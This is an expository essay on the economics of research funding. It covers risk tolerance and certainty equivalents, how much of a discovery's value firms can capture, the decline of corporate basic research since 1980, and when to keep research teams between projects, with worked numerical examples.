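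No discovery can earn more than the world economy produces, so real payoffs must have a finite standard deviation. This doesn't help a funder with 150 projects much, because the limit is far above any payoff it is likely to see. Sornette and Zajdenweber also simulated a country that spends 1% of its income on research. Growth came mostly from a few lucky discoveries, with long unproductive periods between them. They conclude that mainly countries and large companies can afford such spending, since they can survive the wait.

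### How staged funding changes the calculation

Funding in stages lets the same budget cover more projects. The project from the previous section costs 100, including 10 for a test that it passes 20% of the time. A funder with 3,000 could commit to 30 of these projects and have a 79% chance of at least one success. If it paid for the tests first, its expected spending would be 28 per project. It could then start 90 projects and have a 99% chance of at least one success. It would expect to spend 2,520, leaving 480 in reserve in case more projects passed than expected. The reserve would be too small if the results were strongly correlated, because many projects might pass and need money at once.

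Staging also weakens the effect of correlation on risk. In *A real options perspective on R&D portfolio diversification*, van Bekkum, Pennings and Smit (2009) simulated two projects that a firm would finish only if they turned out to be worth more than the remaining cost, and measured risk by the variance. If the firm had to finish both projects, a correlation of 0.5 between their values would raise the variance by 50% compared with independent projects, but the right to stop reduced that increase to about 30%. A correlation of −0.5 would cut the variance by 50% if the firm had to finish both, but by only about 10% if it could stop.

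Looking for projects that succeed when others fail is not worth much effort, because a firm can cancel a project that is going badly and spend nothing more on it. This prevents large late losses, so two related projects can't both incur them, and a gain on one has no such loss on the other to offset. Long shots are an extreme case. Even if two projects each had a 5% chance of success and could never both succeed, the correlation between their outcomes would be only −0.05.

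Van Bekkum and colleagues conclude that a funder can bear the risk of specialising in one field while its projects are young, and should diversify more as they mature. A specialised funder may also gain from shared knowledge. But their result doesn't make the 150 projects that all rely on one idea any safer, because the correlation of 0.1 is already between final outcomes, after the funder has stopped the projects that failed.

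### What a risky project is worth to a firm

So far, the calculations show how much risk a portfolio carries, but not how much a firm should accept. Decision analysts often answer this with a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a firm would consider as good as a gamble. A common version uses exponential utility, which values an outcome x at −exp(−x / R). The certainty equivalent is then

CE = −R × ln(E[exp(−x / R)])

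R is the firm's risk tolerance, a sum of money that indicates how large a gamble the firm can accept before the spread of possible outcomes matters much. It is roughly the amount at which the firm would be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that wins R or loses half of R.

Project B leaves a firm 390 ahead with a 5% chance and 10 behind with a 95% chance. If R is 1,000:

CE = −1,000 × ln(0.05 × e^(−0.39) + 0.95 × e^(0.01)) = +6.6

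The firm should fund B, though it values B at less than the project's expected gain of 10. If R is 100, the certainty equivalent is −5.0 and the firm should refuse. The firm should fund B only if R is above about 243.

A firm with an R of 100 that refuses B should still want part of it. A tenth of B costs 1 and has a 5% chance of returning 40, which is worth +0.66 to the firm. The firm's best share is about 18%, which is worth +0.80. For a project with B's odds, the best stake is about 1.8% of R, whatever R is. A firm that can't bear the risk of a whole long shot should look for partners before turning it down.

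Funding more projects is not a substitute for sharing them. With exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent projects add up. If one B is worth −5.0 to a firm, ten are worth −50, because they put ten times as much money at risk. A tenth share in each of ten Bs costs the same as one whole B but is worth +6.6 to the same firm, because it spreads the same sum over more projects.

Correlated projects are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Two independent Bs are worth 13.2 to a firm with an R of 1,000. If the two always succeed or fail together, they are worth only 7.9, so the second adds 1.3 instead of 6.6.

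Analysts sometimes approximate the certainty equivalent by subtracting the variance divided by 2R from the expected gain. For B, this gives 6.2 if R is 1,000, which is close enough. If R is 100, it gives −28, which makes no sense for a project that can't lose more than 10. Most of B's variance comes from the chance of a very large gain, which the approximation treats as a danger. It is accurate only for gambles small compared with R, so a firm that uses it will reject some long shots it should accept.

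### Rules of thumb for risk tolerance

The value of B depends heavily on R, and the usual advice on choosing R has little evidence behind it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard suggested starting with a sixth of the book value of a firm's equity, which is the shareholders' stake as recorded in its accounts. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) reproduces the data behind this rule. They cover three oil and chemical companies whose executives Howard interviewed in the mid-1970s.

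| Company | Risk tolerance ($ million) | Book value of equity ($ million) | Market value of equity ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1,000 | 940 |
| B | 1,000 | 6,500 | 4,600 |
| C | 2,000 | 12,000 | 9,900 |

Howard's associates later suggested a fifth of the market value instead. The two rules gave similar answers in the 1970s, when these companies' shares were worth less than their book value. By 2006, large American companies typically had a market value about 3.6 times their book value, so the rules gave very different answers. A third rule, for an oil company's exploration division, is a quarter of its yearly exploration budget.

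Bickel applied all three rules to ExxonMobil's 2005 accounts. The budget rule gave a risk tolerance of $241 million, the book-value rule $18.5 billion and the market-value rule $70.4 billion. A project that cost $100 million and had a 5% chance of returning $4 billion would have a certainty equivalent of −$88 million under the budget rule and +$81 million under the book-value rule. An exploration manager could therefore reject a project that head office would want to fund.

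The rules also describe what executives said they would accept, and nobody had shown that these were good choices for their firms. Three interviews can't establish whether a sixth of book value is a better choice than half or twice book value.

### The case for near-neutral firms

Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, derives a firm's risk tolerance from that of its shareholders. Suppose ten people, each with a risk tolerance of 100, own equal shares of a firm. If the firm funds B, each of them gets a tenth of it, worth +0.66. They would all want the firm to fund it, so the firm should act as if its risk tolerance were 1,000, the sum of theirs.

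In general, a shareholder with a risk tolerance of r who owns a fraction s of the firm wants it to have a risk tolerance of r / s. Someone with a risk tolerance of $50,000 who owns a millionth of a company would want it to use one of $50 billion. Smith proves that if shareholders disagree, the firm's risk tolerance should lie between the lowest and the highest of these figures. Smith concludes that large companies with diversified shareholders should have far higher risk tolerances than the rules of thumb suggest, and should be almost risk-neutral about all but their largest gambles.

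The argument applies to risks unrelated to the rest of the economy, such as the chance that a molecule turns out to be toxic, but not to the chance that a recession reduces demand for the drug. The argument also depends on who owns the firm. A founder with a risk tolerance of $10 million who owns half of a company would want it to use a risk tolerance of only $20 million, and might reasonably refuse a project that a listed company should accept.

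One objection is that a loss can harm a firm beyond the money lost. A firm close to bankruptcy may lose customers, suppliers and staff, or have to offer generous terms to keep them. A firm that runs short of cash may also have to give up good projects because outside money costs more than its own. Even diversified shareholders bear these costs, so a firm acting in their interests should take them into account.

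Bickel estimated how much caution such costs justify. In his model of bankruptcy risk, the firm's risk tolerance is

R = (1 + k × f) / (k × g)

where k is the cost of financial distress, f is how fast the chance of distress rises as the firm loses money, and g is how fast f itself rises. One of his examples is a firm with debts of 35% of its expected value and a 1.5% chance of default. If distress would destroy a fifth of the firm's value (an assumed figure), R is about 5.6 times that value. That is roughly 40 times what the market-value rule would give. Bickel found that expensive outside finance also justifies little caution. Conflicts of interest between shareholders and managers explain more of it, though still only part.

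This formula describes small gambles by an established company. If a long shot used up a fifth of the same firm's value and failed, the firm's chance of default would rise from 1.5% to 6.7%. The extra expected cost of distress would be about 1% of the firm's value, which a good enough project could still justify. A startup with one project and a year's cash is much less able to absorb a loss, and Bickel's examples don't apply to it.

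### Cash and novel drugs

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, found that extra cash changes which research large firms consider worthwhile. It shouldn't have this effect if the firms were nearly risk-neutral. They measured a drug's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of earlier drug candidates. Novel drugs were less likely to win approval but were based on more valuable patents, so firms had to choose between safety and a larger payoff.

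Firms with more cash may differ from others in many ways, so Krieger and colleagues needed a change in cash that had little to do with a firm's research. They used the introduction of Medicare Part D, which extended the US government's health insurance for older people to cover prescription drugs. Some firms gained much more than others because of the drugs they already sold. The firms that gained the most cash increased their investment in novel drugs more than the others did, and higher expected returns on the new drugs didn't account for the difference (Healthcare Economist, 2025).

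The effect held even for profitable public companies, which could presumably have paid for novel research already. Krieger and colleagues think outside finance is expensive enough to make firms protect their cash by choosing safer drugs, and that firms take more risk when extra cash makes a failure less threatening. Bickel's estimates suggest this motive should be weak in a large company. Drug development may be an exception, because a firm that runs short of money before Phase III can lose most of the value of its earlier work. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders would like, and feel safer taking risks when the firm has money to spare.

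The two explanations call for different remedies. If outside finance is the problem, a firm could keep a larger reserve or sell shares in its riskiest projects to partners. If managers are too cautious, a larger reserve might encourage them to take more risk, but shareholders would be leaving money idle to reassure managers.

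## Telling basic research from a commercial bet

Even a firm with plenty of cash and a high risk tolerance may be right to refuse a long shot that would be very good for society, because others might receive most of the payoff. How much of it the firm could keep depends largely on whether the project is a commercial bet or basic research.

A commercial bet aims at a specific product or process, so the firm can estimate what customers would pay and how long it could hold off imitators. Basic research aims at understanding, and nobody can list its uses in advance. Many of those uses may turn up in markets where the firm sells nothing. A firm should insist on a sales forecast for a commercial bet, but any sales forecast it demands for basic research will be invented.

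Official labels don't always separate basic research from a commercial bet. The US National Science Foundation defines basic research as study "without specific applications in mind" (quoted in *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019). But as Harvard's Belfer Center points out, work in any of the usual categories (basic research, applied research and development) may aim either to build knowledge or to create products. Asking who would gain from a success is more useful than relying on the label.

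### The capture test

Suppose a project costs 5 and has a 1% chance of a discovery worth 1,000 to society. It is worth 10 in expectation, twice its cost. A firm that could keep only a fraction of the 1,000 would expect the same fraction of the 10, so it must capture at least half to break even. In general, the share it needs is

s = K / (p × W)

where K is the project's cost, p is its chance of success and W is the present value of a success to society. If s is above 100%, the project isn't worth its cost to anyone.

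Basic research often takes decades to become useful, which raises the share of the benefits a firm must capture to justify funding it. If the discovery took 20 years to pay off, the 1,000 would be worth 554 today at a discount rate of 3%, and the firm would have to capture 90% of it. At a discount rate of 10%, the 1,000 would be worth only 149, and even a funder that counted the benefits to everyone should refuse the project.

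The firm should also subtract any harm to its existing business. If it could keep 600 of the 1,000, its expected gain would be 6 and it should go ahead. But if competitors could use the discovery to take 150 of its other profits, the expected gain would fall to 4.5, less than the project costs.

### Why firms underinvest

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) gave one of the classic explanations of why firms fund too little basic research. It argued that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields, so a firm that works in only a few of them can use only part of what it discovers.

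Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons why firms would spend too little on research of any kind. The first is risk. A firm can't buy full insurance against a failed project, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large company with many small projects can insure itself, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

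The second reason is that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents help only partly. If a firm discovers that a metal resists heat, a patent might let it charge people who use the metal. But the discovery might also lead another inventor to test related metals, and no workable patent law could make that inventor pay for the idea.

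The third reason is that one more person can use a discovery at almost no extra cost. The best price for society is therefore close to zero, which would leave the discoverer with almost nothing. When a firm manages to charge for its discovery, some people who could have benefited go without it.

These problems are worst for basic research because its results are mainly useful for further research. Arrow thought basic research would usually be commercially valuable to a firm only if the firm could stop others from using the results, and stopping them would slow everyone else's research.

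Arrow's analysis also suggests that firms capture a smaller share of the benefits from major inventions than from minor ones, even when patents work perfectly. Suppose a product in a competitive industry costs 60 to make, and customers buy 100 − P units at price P. An inventor who cuts the cost to 50 can earn 400 in royalties, which is 89% of the benefit to society if the invention were free to use. An inventor who cuts the cost to 10 can earn 2,025, or 62% of the potential benefit. A firm deciding whether to attempt a very large improvement would therefore leave a larger share of its value out of the calculation.

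Nelson later revised part of the argument in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), saying he had been wrong to assume that basic researchers have little interest in practical uses. His study of the transistor had changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley then developed a new theory to explain it, which led to a Nobel Prize.

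Much research in medicine, computer science and materials aims both to explain something and to solve a practical problem. The political scientist Donald Stokes called such research "Pasteur's quadrant". In two surveys that Nelson cites, industrial research executives said fields of this kind had contributed most to their success. A basic research project can therefore have a plausible use, which makes it easier for a firm to guess whether it would benefit.

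Nelson had also assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic science, but a US court had upheld a patent on purified adrenaline decades earlier, and the patent office later granted patents on isolated genes. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolated natural DNA isn't patentable. A patent may let a firm capture more of a discovery's value, but Nelson argued that patents on basic findings are harmful because they let one owner decide who may work on the next step.

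### What follows for public and philanthropic funders

Arrow concluded that governments, or other funders that don't need to make a profit, should pay for research that firms neglect. The National Academies' *Economic Perspectives on Public Support for Research* acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public subsidies but concludes that the evidence supports the general presumption that markets alone would fund too little research.

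These funders should look for projects that are worth their cost to society but not to any firm. A firm that could keep 30% of the discovery worth 1,000 would expect 3 from a project costing 5. A grant of slightly more than 2 would persuade it to go ahead, and everyone else would expect to gain 7. If the firm could keep 60%, it would fund the project anyway, and the grant would only add to its profits. A philanthropic funder also has to check whether a government is about to fund the project.

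The gain of 7 depends on other people being able to use the results. Nelson argued in 1959 that universities and public laboratories were usually better places for basic research than firms because they were more likely to make their findings public. A funder that pays a firm to do basic research should therefore consider requiring it to publish the results.

Akcigit and colleagues estimated the size of the uncaptured benefits using a model of the economy that they fitted to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. They found that firms failed to capture 68% of the spillovers from basic research to other industries. In the 2017 version of the study, they had put the figure at 89%. The estimate depends on how they specify the model, but both versions support the same policy.

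That policy is to subsidise basic research much more than applied research. In the 2019 version, the best subsidy rates were 49% for basic research and 11% for applied research. A single rate for both did much less good, because competition already led firms to do too much applied research. Separate rates would give firms a reason to relabel applied projects as basic, but Akcigit and colleagues found that they were still worthwhile as long as firms misclassified less than about half of the research.

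Deciding how much to spend in total is harder. Arrow suggested increasing the research budget if past research had earned more than other investments, and reducing it if research had earned less. This rule is sensible in principle, but if returns are as skewed as Scherer and Harhoff found, the average over a few decades could depend on a handful of discoveries. Arrow agreed with Klein that a funder choosing projects should start with several approaches and narrow them down later.

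### Why some firms pay for basic research anyway

Economist Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 paper *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* offers several explanations, according to AcaWiki's summary. Basic research is a very long-term investment, so it suits established firms that can plan far ahead. Some of it is accidental, because people working on a practical problem sometimes make a major scientific discovery. In markets where a government is the main buyer, basic research can also show that a firm is competent.

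Rosenberg also thought that firms often have to take part in a research community to keep up with it. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". Improving this ability can justify a laboratory that never makes a major discovery. Suppose science done elsewhere could be worth 100 a year to a firm, but the firm notices and uses only 5% of it. A laboratory that cost 5 a year and raised this share to 12% would bring in an extra 7 a year, more than it cost. Firms may also let scientists do basic research because this helps to attract and keep them.

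There is some evidence for absorptive capacity. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) found that firms whose scientists publish also cite more recent science in their patents. The scientists may help their firms keep up with new research, but firms in fast-moving fields may simply have more reason both to publish and to cite recent work.

A head start can also be valuable, even if the firm can't keep its discovery to itself for long. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, quote a former Bell Labs researcher's comparison of two discoveries. Xerox brought photocopying to market in 1950, 13 years after its invention, and other companies showed so little interest that Xerox had several years to patent related techniques. When IBM's Zurich laboratory announced its discovery of high-temperature superconductivity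 in the 1980s, other groups made further important discoveries within weeks. If the field had become commercially important, IBM would have had to share the profits.

A wide product range gives a firm more places to use an unexpected result. Suppose 300 of the discovery's value of 1,000 would arise in the firm's own industry, 200 in a second industry and 500 elsewhere, and a firm can keep 60% of the value in any industry where it sells. A firm in the first industry alone would keep 180, and one in both industries would keep 300. With a 1% chance of success, the project is worth 1.8 to the first firm and 3 to the second on average, so both should refuse to spend 5 on it. A firm in every industry would keep 600, which makes the project worth 6 on average, so it should accept.

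Nelson made this argument in 1959, using DuPont as an example. The chemist Wallace Carothers began studying long-chain molecules there without a particular product in mind, but DuPont sold so many kinds of chemicals that it expected almost any breakthrough to be useful. The research led to nylon. Consistent with the argument, Akcigit and colleagues found in the French data that firms active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research spending to basic research, and this wasn't just because those firms were larger.

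### Internal use and rivals' use

The 2020 study by Arora and colleagues tests whether firms do less research when competitors benefit from it. It covers 3,807 listed American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015, along with about 800,000 scientific papers by their employees and 1.3 million patents they held. The researchers measured a firm's use of its own science by counting how often its patents cited its papers. They measured rivals' use by counting citations to those papers in other firms' patents, giving more weight to firms that sold similar products.

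When firms used more of their own science, they had a higher stock market value relative to their assets and later published more papers. Both measures were lower when rivals used more of that science. The researchers estimated that about 0.64 extra citations from a firm's own patents would offset the effect of one extra citation from a rival on the firm's later publications.

Judging by their patents, few firms used their own science. Of 2,781 firms that published papers, only 734 ever cited one of their own papers in their patents. Papers that a firm cited were also almost ten times as likely to be cited by other firms. A firm therefore can't easily choose research that only it will find useful.

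These patterns don't prove that firms cut research because rivals use their science. Good papers may attract more citations from everyone, but that would make rivals' citations look beneficial, so it can't explain why they were associated with lower values. To test causation more directly, Arora and colleagues used differences in tax credits that made research cheaper for some rivals than for others, and they estimated a larger harm. But a tax credit can also help a rival develop better products without using the firm's science, so some of the estimated harm may come from ordinary competition.

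The study also found that firms that had published more papers went on to produce more patents for a given amount of R&D spending. Most of this association remained after the researchers accounted for patents that cited the papers. Research may help a firm's engineers see which approaches are worth trying, even when no invention uses a particular paper. A manager who counts only products that came directly from a laboratory would miss this indirect benefit.

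### The rise of corporate science

American firms did almost no scientific research in 1900. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) covers 466 firms that held patents between the world wars. By then, 67% of them had a research laboratory and 43% had published scientific papers, although the top 8% of publishing firms produced three-quarters of the papers.

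Inventions increasingly depended on science, and American universities lagged behind European ones in important fields. General Electric, for example, had exhausted trial and error as a way to stop its light bulbs from blackening. Irving Langmuir, a chemist it had hired after his doctorate in Germany, found that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament. He proposed filling the bulb with inert gas instead of improving the vacuum. General Electric could use the solution in a product it already sold, and Langmuir's work also led to fundamental discoveries in surface chemistry.

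The firms that invested in science were typically large companies in industries with few competitors. This challenges another of Arrow's results, that a monopolist gains less from a new invention because it already earns high profits. In the industry described earlier, cutting the cost from 60 to 50 would raise a monopolist's profit by only 225, while an outside inventor could earn 400 in royalties from competing firms. But Arrow allowed that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's benefits, and the interwar evidence suggests this advantage mattered more for science. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and successful research may also have helped some firms become large.

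Corporate laboratories grew further after the Second World War. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018, *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*). The lab's inventions included the transistor and the Unix operating system.

### Explaining the decline after 1980

Basic and applied research together fell from over 31% of the R&D that American companies funded and carried out themselves in 1985 to about 20% in 2008, and stayed near that level. AT&T parted with Bell Labs in 1996, Xerox made its Palo Alto laboratory a separate company in 2002, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016. Relative to their sales, the firms in the 2020 study published about 60% fewer papers at the end of the period than at the start.

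The fall was mainly in research's share of R&D, and companies still spend heavily on research. US businesses invested about $85 billion in basic and applied research in 2017 and nearly $90 billion in 2020, when they accounted for almost half of the country's research investment. Their role in basic research alone is smaller. Akcigit and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms carried out about 22% of American basic research in the mid-1990s.

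Researchers have proposed several explanations for the decline:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Firms publish less to protect their secrets | Publications fell while patents rose | Publications fell most in basic science, where there is less to hide |
| Science has become less useful | Companies buying other firms pay less for their scientific record | Patents cite science as often as before, and the science they cite is no older |
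| Imports increased competition | Research fell more where Chinese imports grew more | Research's share began to fall long before China's export boom of the 2000s |
| Firms narrowed their product range | Firms that narrowed most also cut publications most | Firms may have cut both for the same financial reasons |
| Universities and start-ups took over | University patents and start-ups grew rapidly | University research had already grown rapidly while corporate laboratories were thriving |
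| Rivals use a firm's science more | Rivals' citations grew faster than the firm's own | It probably explains only part of the fall |

Most of the evidence on the first four comes from a 2015 study by Arora and colleagues, who argue convincingly against the first two. If firms were merely hiding valuable research, their acquirers should still have paid for it, but the premium for a strong scientific record fell. Narrowing was strongly linked to publishing less. Moving from the tenth of firms that narrowed least to the tenth that narrowed most was associated with a drop in publications equal to 87% of the average.

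The 2018 study by Arora and colleagues argues that universities first helped corporate laboratories by training scientists, and later competed with them by supplying inventions that large firms could license or buy. The timing fits better if the important change was in how universities sold their work. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let them own patents on publicly funded discoveries, and the number of start-ups formed each year around university inventions rose from under 200 in 1995 to more than 900 in 2015. Society may still lose something when large firms rely on start-ups, because a firm can win customers by buying one of several similar inventions even if the others would have served the public just as well.

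The 2015 study found no evidence that firms had more trouble keeping the benefits of their research, but the 2020 study did. Rivals' citations to a firm's papers rose by about 350%, while the firm's own citations to them rose by about 150%. Arora and colleagues estimate that the net effect could explain up to 40% of the fall in publications.

That estimate is probably too high. It multiplies the percentage rise in citations by the percentage effect of a small change, which overstates the effect of changes this large. The statistical model relates logarithms to each other, so a 350% increase multiplies publications by 4.5^(−0.146), or 0.80. The rise in firms' own use multiplies them by 2.5^0.083, or 1.08. The two effects together would reduce publications by about 13%, a modest part of a 60% fall.

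Several of these explanations are compatible, and the capture test shows how they could combine. A narrower firm can use fewer of its discoveries, and faster rivals leave it less time to profit from them. If it can also buy similar inventions from a start-up, its own laboratory adds less value. A project that passed the test in 1960 could fail it today for all three reasons, even if the science were just as valuable to society.

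### Google and cold fusion

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most scientists abandoned the subject. In 2015 Google began paying a group of about 30 researchers to investigate it again. The project cost about $10 million, according to the journal *Nature*.

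In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues explained that they investigated cold fusion because they thought scientists might have dismissed it too early and that the stigma had since discouraged careful experiments. They tried to load palladium with large amounts of hydrogen, looked for unexplained heat from metal powders, and searched for signs of nuclear reactions. They found no evidence of cold fusion.

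The project had an identifiable payoff, cheap clean energy, so Google could have assessed it as a commercial bet. Suppose a working method would be worth $1 trillion to society and Google could keep 5% of that, or $50 billion. Ignoring delays and development costs, the $10 million would break even for Google at a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, and for society at 1 in 100,000. This calculation shows why someone might fund an idea that is almost certainly wrong. But it would also justify funding a great many other such ideas, so the funder still needs some physical reason to think this one has a chance as high as 1 in 5,000.

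The null result lowers that chance more if the experiments were likely to detect a real effect. If they had a 50% chance of detecting one, the result would cut the chance that the effect is real from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The team found it difficult to reach the highest concentrations of hydrogen in palladium, which some proponents consider essential, so the experiments didn't rule out every version of the claim.

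The project produced better instruments for measuring heat and new knowledge about metals that contain a lot of hydrogen. The team published its work, so anyone can use these by-products, and Google has no obvious way to keep most of their value. These benefits would justify the project only if they were worth more than what $10 million would have bought in ordinary materials research. A researcher who wanted to study those metals for their own sake might have designed different experiments.

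### When "it is basic research" is a good excuse

A public or philanthropic funder can reasonably accept a project with a weak commercial case if the benefits would go to many people, the researchers will share their results, and nobody else is likely to pay. The funder should then compare the project with other basic research. A good project addresses a question whose answer, whatever it is, would change what other researchers do.

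A firm can fund basic research without forecasting a product, but it should still be able to say how it expects to benefit. For example, its engineers may need to understand a material they already use, or the work may help them follow a fast-moving field. The firm can then set a budget for such research and judge the whole programme over many years, since a forecast for each project would be guesswork. If only others are likely to benefit, the firm should look for a grant or a partner, or openly treat the spending as a donation.

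Unknown uses can't excuse the poor prospects of a project with a named product. If a team proposes a new battery that would cost twice as much as its competitors, the use is known and the problem is the cost. If the team has also found an interesting question in chemistry, it should propose a study of that question, which might need three chemists for a year instead of a pilot factory.

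## Deciding whether to keep researchers between projects

When a firm stops a project, it has to decide what to do with the people who worked on it. Some can move to other projects, but a specialised team may have nothing profitable to do for years. Keeping the team can still be worth the salaries, because the firm can start work quickly if an opportunity appears and it keeps unwritten knowledge that it would otherwise lose.

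### What an idle team is worth

Suppose a team's salaries come to 10 a year and it does odd jobs for the rest of the firm worth 2, so keeping it costs 8. Each year there is a 30% chance that the firm will need the team for a new project. If the team has gone by then, the firm will have to spend 10 on hiring and training another, and the delay will cost 25. (A one-year delay costs that much if the project is worth 275 and the discount rate is 10%.) Keeping the team for a year is then worth

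0.3 × (10 + 25) = 10.5

This is more than 8, so the firm should keep the team. But some of its members may leave anyway. If departures reduce the option's value by a quarter, it is worth only 0.75 × 10.5 = 7.9, and the firm should let the team go.

Most of the option's value comes from avoiding the delay. If the firm could wait for a new team at no cost, keeping the old one would be worth only 3 a year. The case for keeping an idle team is therefore strongest when a competitor might finish first, and weak when the work could start a year later without much harm.

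The firm should also reconsider as time passes. Suppose it is unsure of the 30% and thinks the yearly chance of needing the team is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After a year in which the team isn't needed, 10% looks more likely and the average chance falls to 24%, which makes the option worth 8.5. After a second such year, the chance is 19% and the option is worth 6.8. The firm should then stop paying to keep the team, even if nobody has left.

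The calculation is different if the firm knows when it will need the team. Without discounting, keeping the team through a four-year gap costs 32, less than the 35 it would cost to rebuild. Keeping it through a five-year gap costs 40, so the firm should let the team go and rebuild it later.

### Submarine designers with no submarine to design

The US Navy faced this decision in the 2000s, when design work on its Virginia-class submarines was ending and it didn't plan to start designing the next class until about 2014. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) compared two policies for the shipyards that did the design work. They could keep more designers and engineers than they needed during the gap, or let the workforce shrink and rebuild it later.

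They found that keeping some of the staff was cheaper. If Electric Boat let its workforce shrink, the next design would take about 18 years instead of 15. The table shows the cheapest number of people to keep at each yard, including those who would still have other work.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Saving compared with letting the workforce shrink | 10% | 36% |
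| Further saving from starting in 2009 and taking 20 years | 17% | 22% |

A longer gap strengthened the case for keeping people, whereas in the simple calculation above it weakens the case. If the next design started in 2018, keeping people would save about 30% at Electric Boat and over 40% at Newport News. The simple calculation treats the cost of rebuilding as fixed, but RAND expected a longer gap to drive away more skilled people and make them less likely to return. Production workers' skills might take three or four years to mature, but some design specialties take decades.

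The estimated savings may be too high, because the shipyards that supplied the data on productivity and hiring costs would also have employed the extra staff. Schank and colleagues also doubted that the yards could find enough useful work to keep people's skills fresh. The designers could improve the existing submarine or draw up new ones that the Navy might never build, but even together these tasks might not replace a real project. Their first recommendation was therefore to consider starting the next design early and spreading it over 20 years. This would give people real work, but the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine went to sea.

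A firm can also keep part of a team. Suppose keeping a third of the team in the first example costs 2.7 a year and reduces the cost of rebuilding and delay from 35 to 20. Keeping this core is worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 a year, a net gain of 1.8. Keeping everyone has a net gain of 2.5, which is better if nobody leaves. But if departures reduce the value by a quarter in both cases, keeping the core still gains 0.7 a year, while keeping the whole team loses 0.1. The core should include someone from each important specialty so that new recruits have people to learn from.

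### Why the employer does not own the option

A firm that keeps a team between projects has to pay for it every year, whereas an investor pays for a share option once. The seller of the option has to honour it, but researchers can resign whenever they like because firms do not own their employees, as Ma, Wang and Wu (2023) note in *Steering Labor Mobility through Innovation*.

Researchers who stay can also bargain. Once an opportunity appears, they may realise that replacing them would cost the firm 35, and they can use an outside offer to ask for part of that sum. If a tenth of the option's value leaves with departing staff and those who stay obtain a fifth of the rest, the firm keeps 0.9 × 0.8 × 10.5 ≈ 7.6, which is less than the team costs.

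The timing of departures matters too. Suppose 15% of the team leaves in a quiet year, but 40% leaves in a year when an opportunity appears, because rivals have noticed the same opportunity and are hiring. On average, 22.5% leave each year. A manager who used that average would value the option at 8.1 and keep the team. But the option pays off only in the years when 40% leave, so it is worth 6.3. A firm should therefore estimate how many of its researchers would stay if their field suddenly became popular, rather than rely on how many left last year.

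One way to keep researchers is to give them work that is useful only inside the firm. Ma and colleagues built a model in which firms choose how firm-specific their projects are, and fitted it to patent and career records of American inventors. Firm-specific work makes inventors less attractive to other employers and weakens their bargaining position. It also leaves the firm with knowledge that is harder to reuse if the inventor is a poor match. Ma and colleagues estimate that inventions would be 24% less firm-specific if firms chose projects for the joint benefit of the firm and the inventor. The effect was strongest for experienced inventors.

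The 24% comes from a model, but changes in state law provide a separate check. When American states enforced non-compete agreements more strictly, making it harder for inventors to join a competitor, firms moved toward broader work. The model predicts this shift because these firms had less need to retain people by other means.

Narrow work suits a firm that knows what it will need the team for. A team kept ready for an unknown opportunity needs broad skills, which are the ones other employers will pay for.

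Firms can also try to protect what a departing researcher might take. *Labor Mobility of Scientists, Technological Diffusion, and the Firm's Patenting Decision* (Kim and Marschke, 2005) showed that, in theory, the risk of scientists leaving should make a firm spend less on research and patent more of its discoveries. Its data on firms supported the prediction about patents. But a patent protects only an invention, so it doesn't help a firm whose main loss is the unwritten knowledge of how to do the work.

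### Do firms smooth research spending to keep their staff?

Firms that value their research teams should avoid cutting research in a bad year and rebuilding it in a good one. The standard argument, given in *Research and Development as Investment* in the Handbook of Technology and Innovation Management, is that at least half of R&D spending usually goes on the pay of scientists and engineers, and firms lose some of their knowledge when these employees leave, so they keep spending steady to avoid layoffs. The handbook cites Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1986) and Lach and Schankerman (1988) for evidence that R&D spending behaves as if it were expensive to adjust. A project may therefore need to earn a high return just to cover the cost of changing the size of the research staff.

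R&D spending is steady. Bloom (2007), in *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, used data from the 1990s to correlate American manufacturers' figures with their own figures from two years earlier. The correlation was 0.69 for R&D rates, 0.27 for investment rates, and less than 0.1 for growth in sales and employment.

Bloom then simulated a firm that pays a cost whenever it changes its level of R&D, for example to hire or dismiss scientists. The firm changes its spending only when the gap between its actual and ideal levels is large enough to justify that cost. When uncertainty is greater, the firm waits for a larger gap, because business may recover soon after it dismisses people or decline soon after it hires them. Uncertainty therefore keeps R&D lower than it would otherwise be at a firm that wants to expand, and higher at a firm that wants to cut back.

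Uncertainty has a large effect if the cost per scientist hired or dismissed is constant, but hardly any if small changes are almost free and only rapid ones are expensive. Bloom notes that there was very little evidence on what these costs are like.

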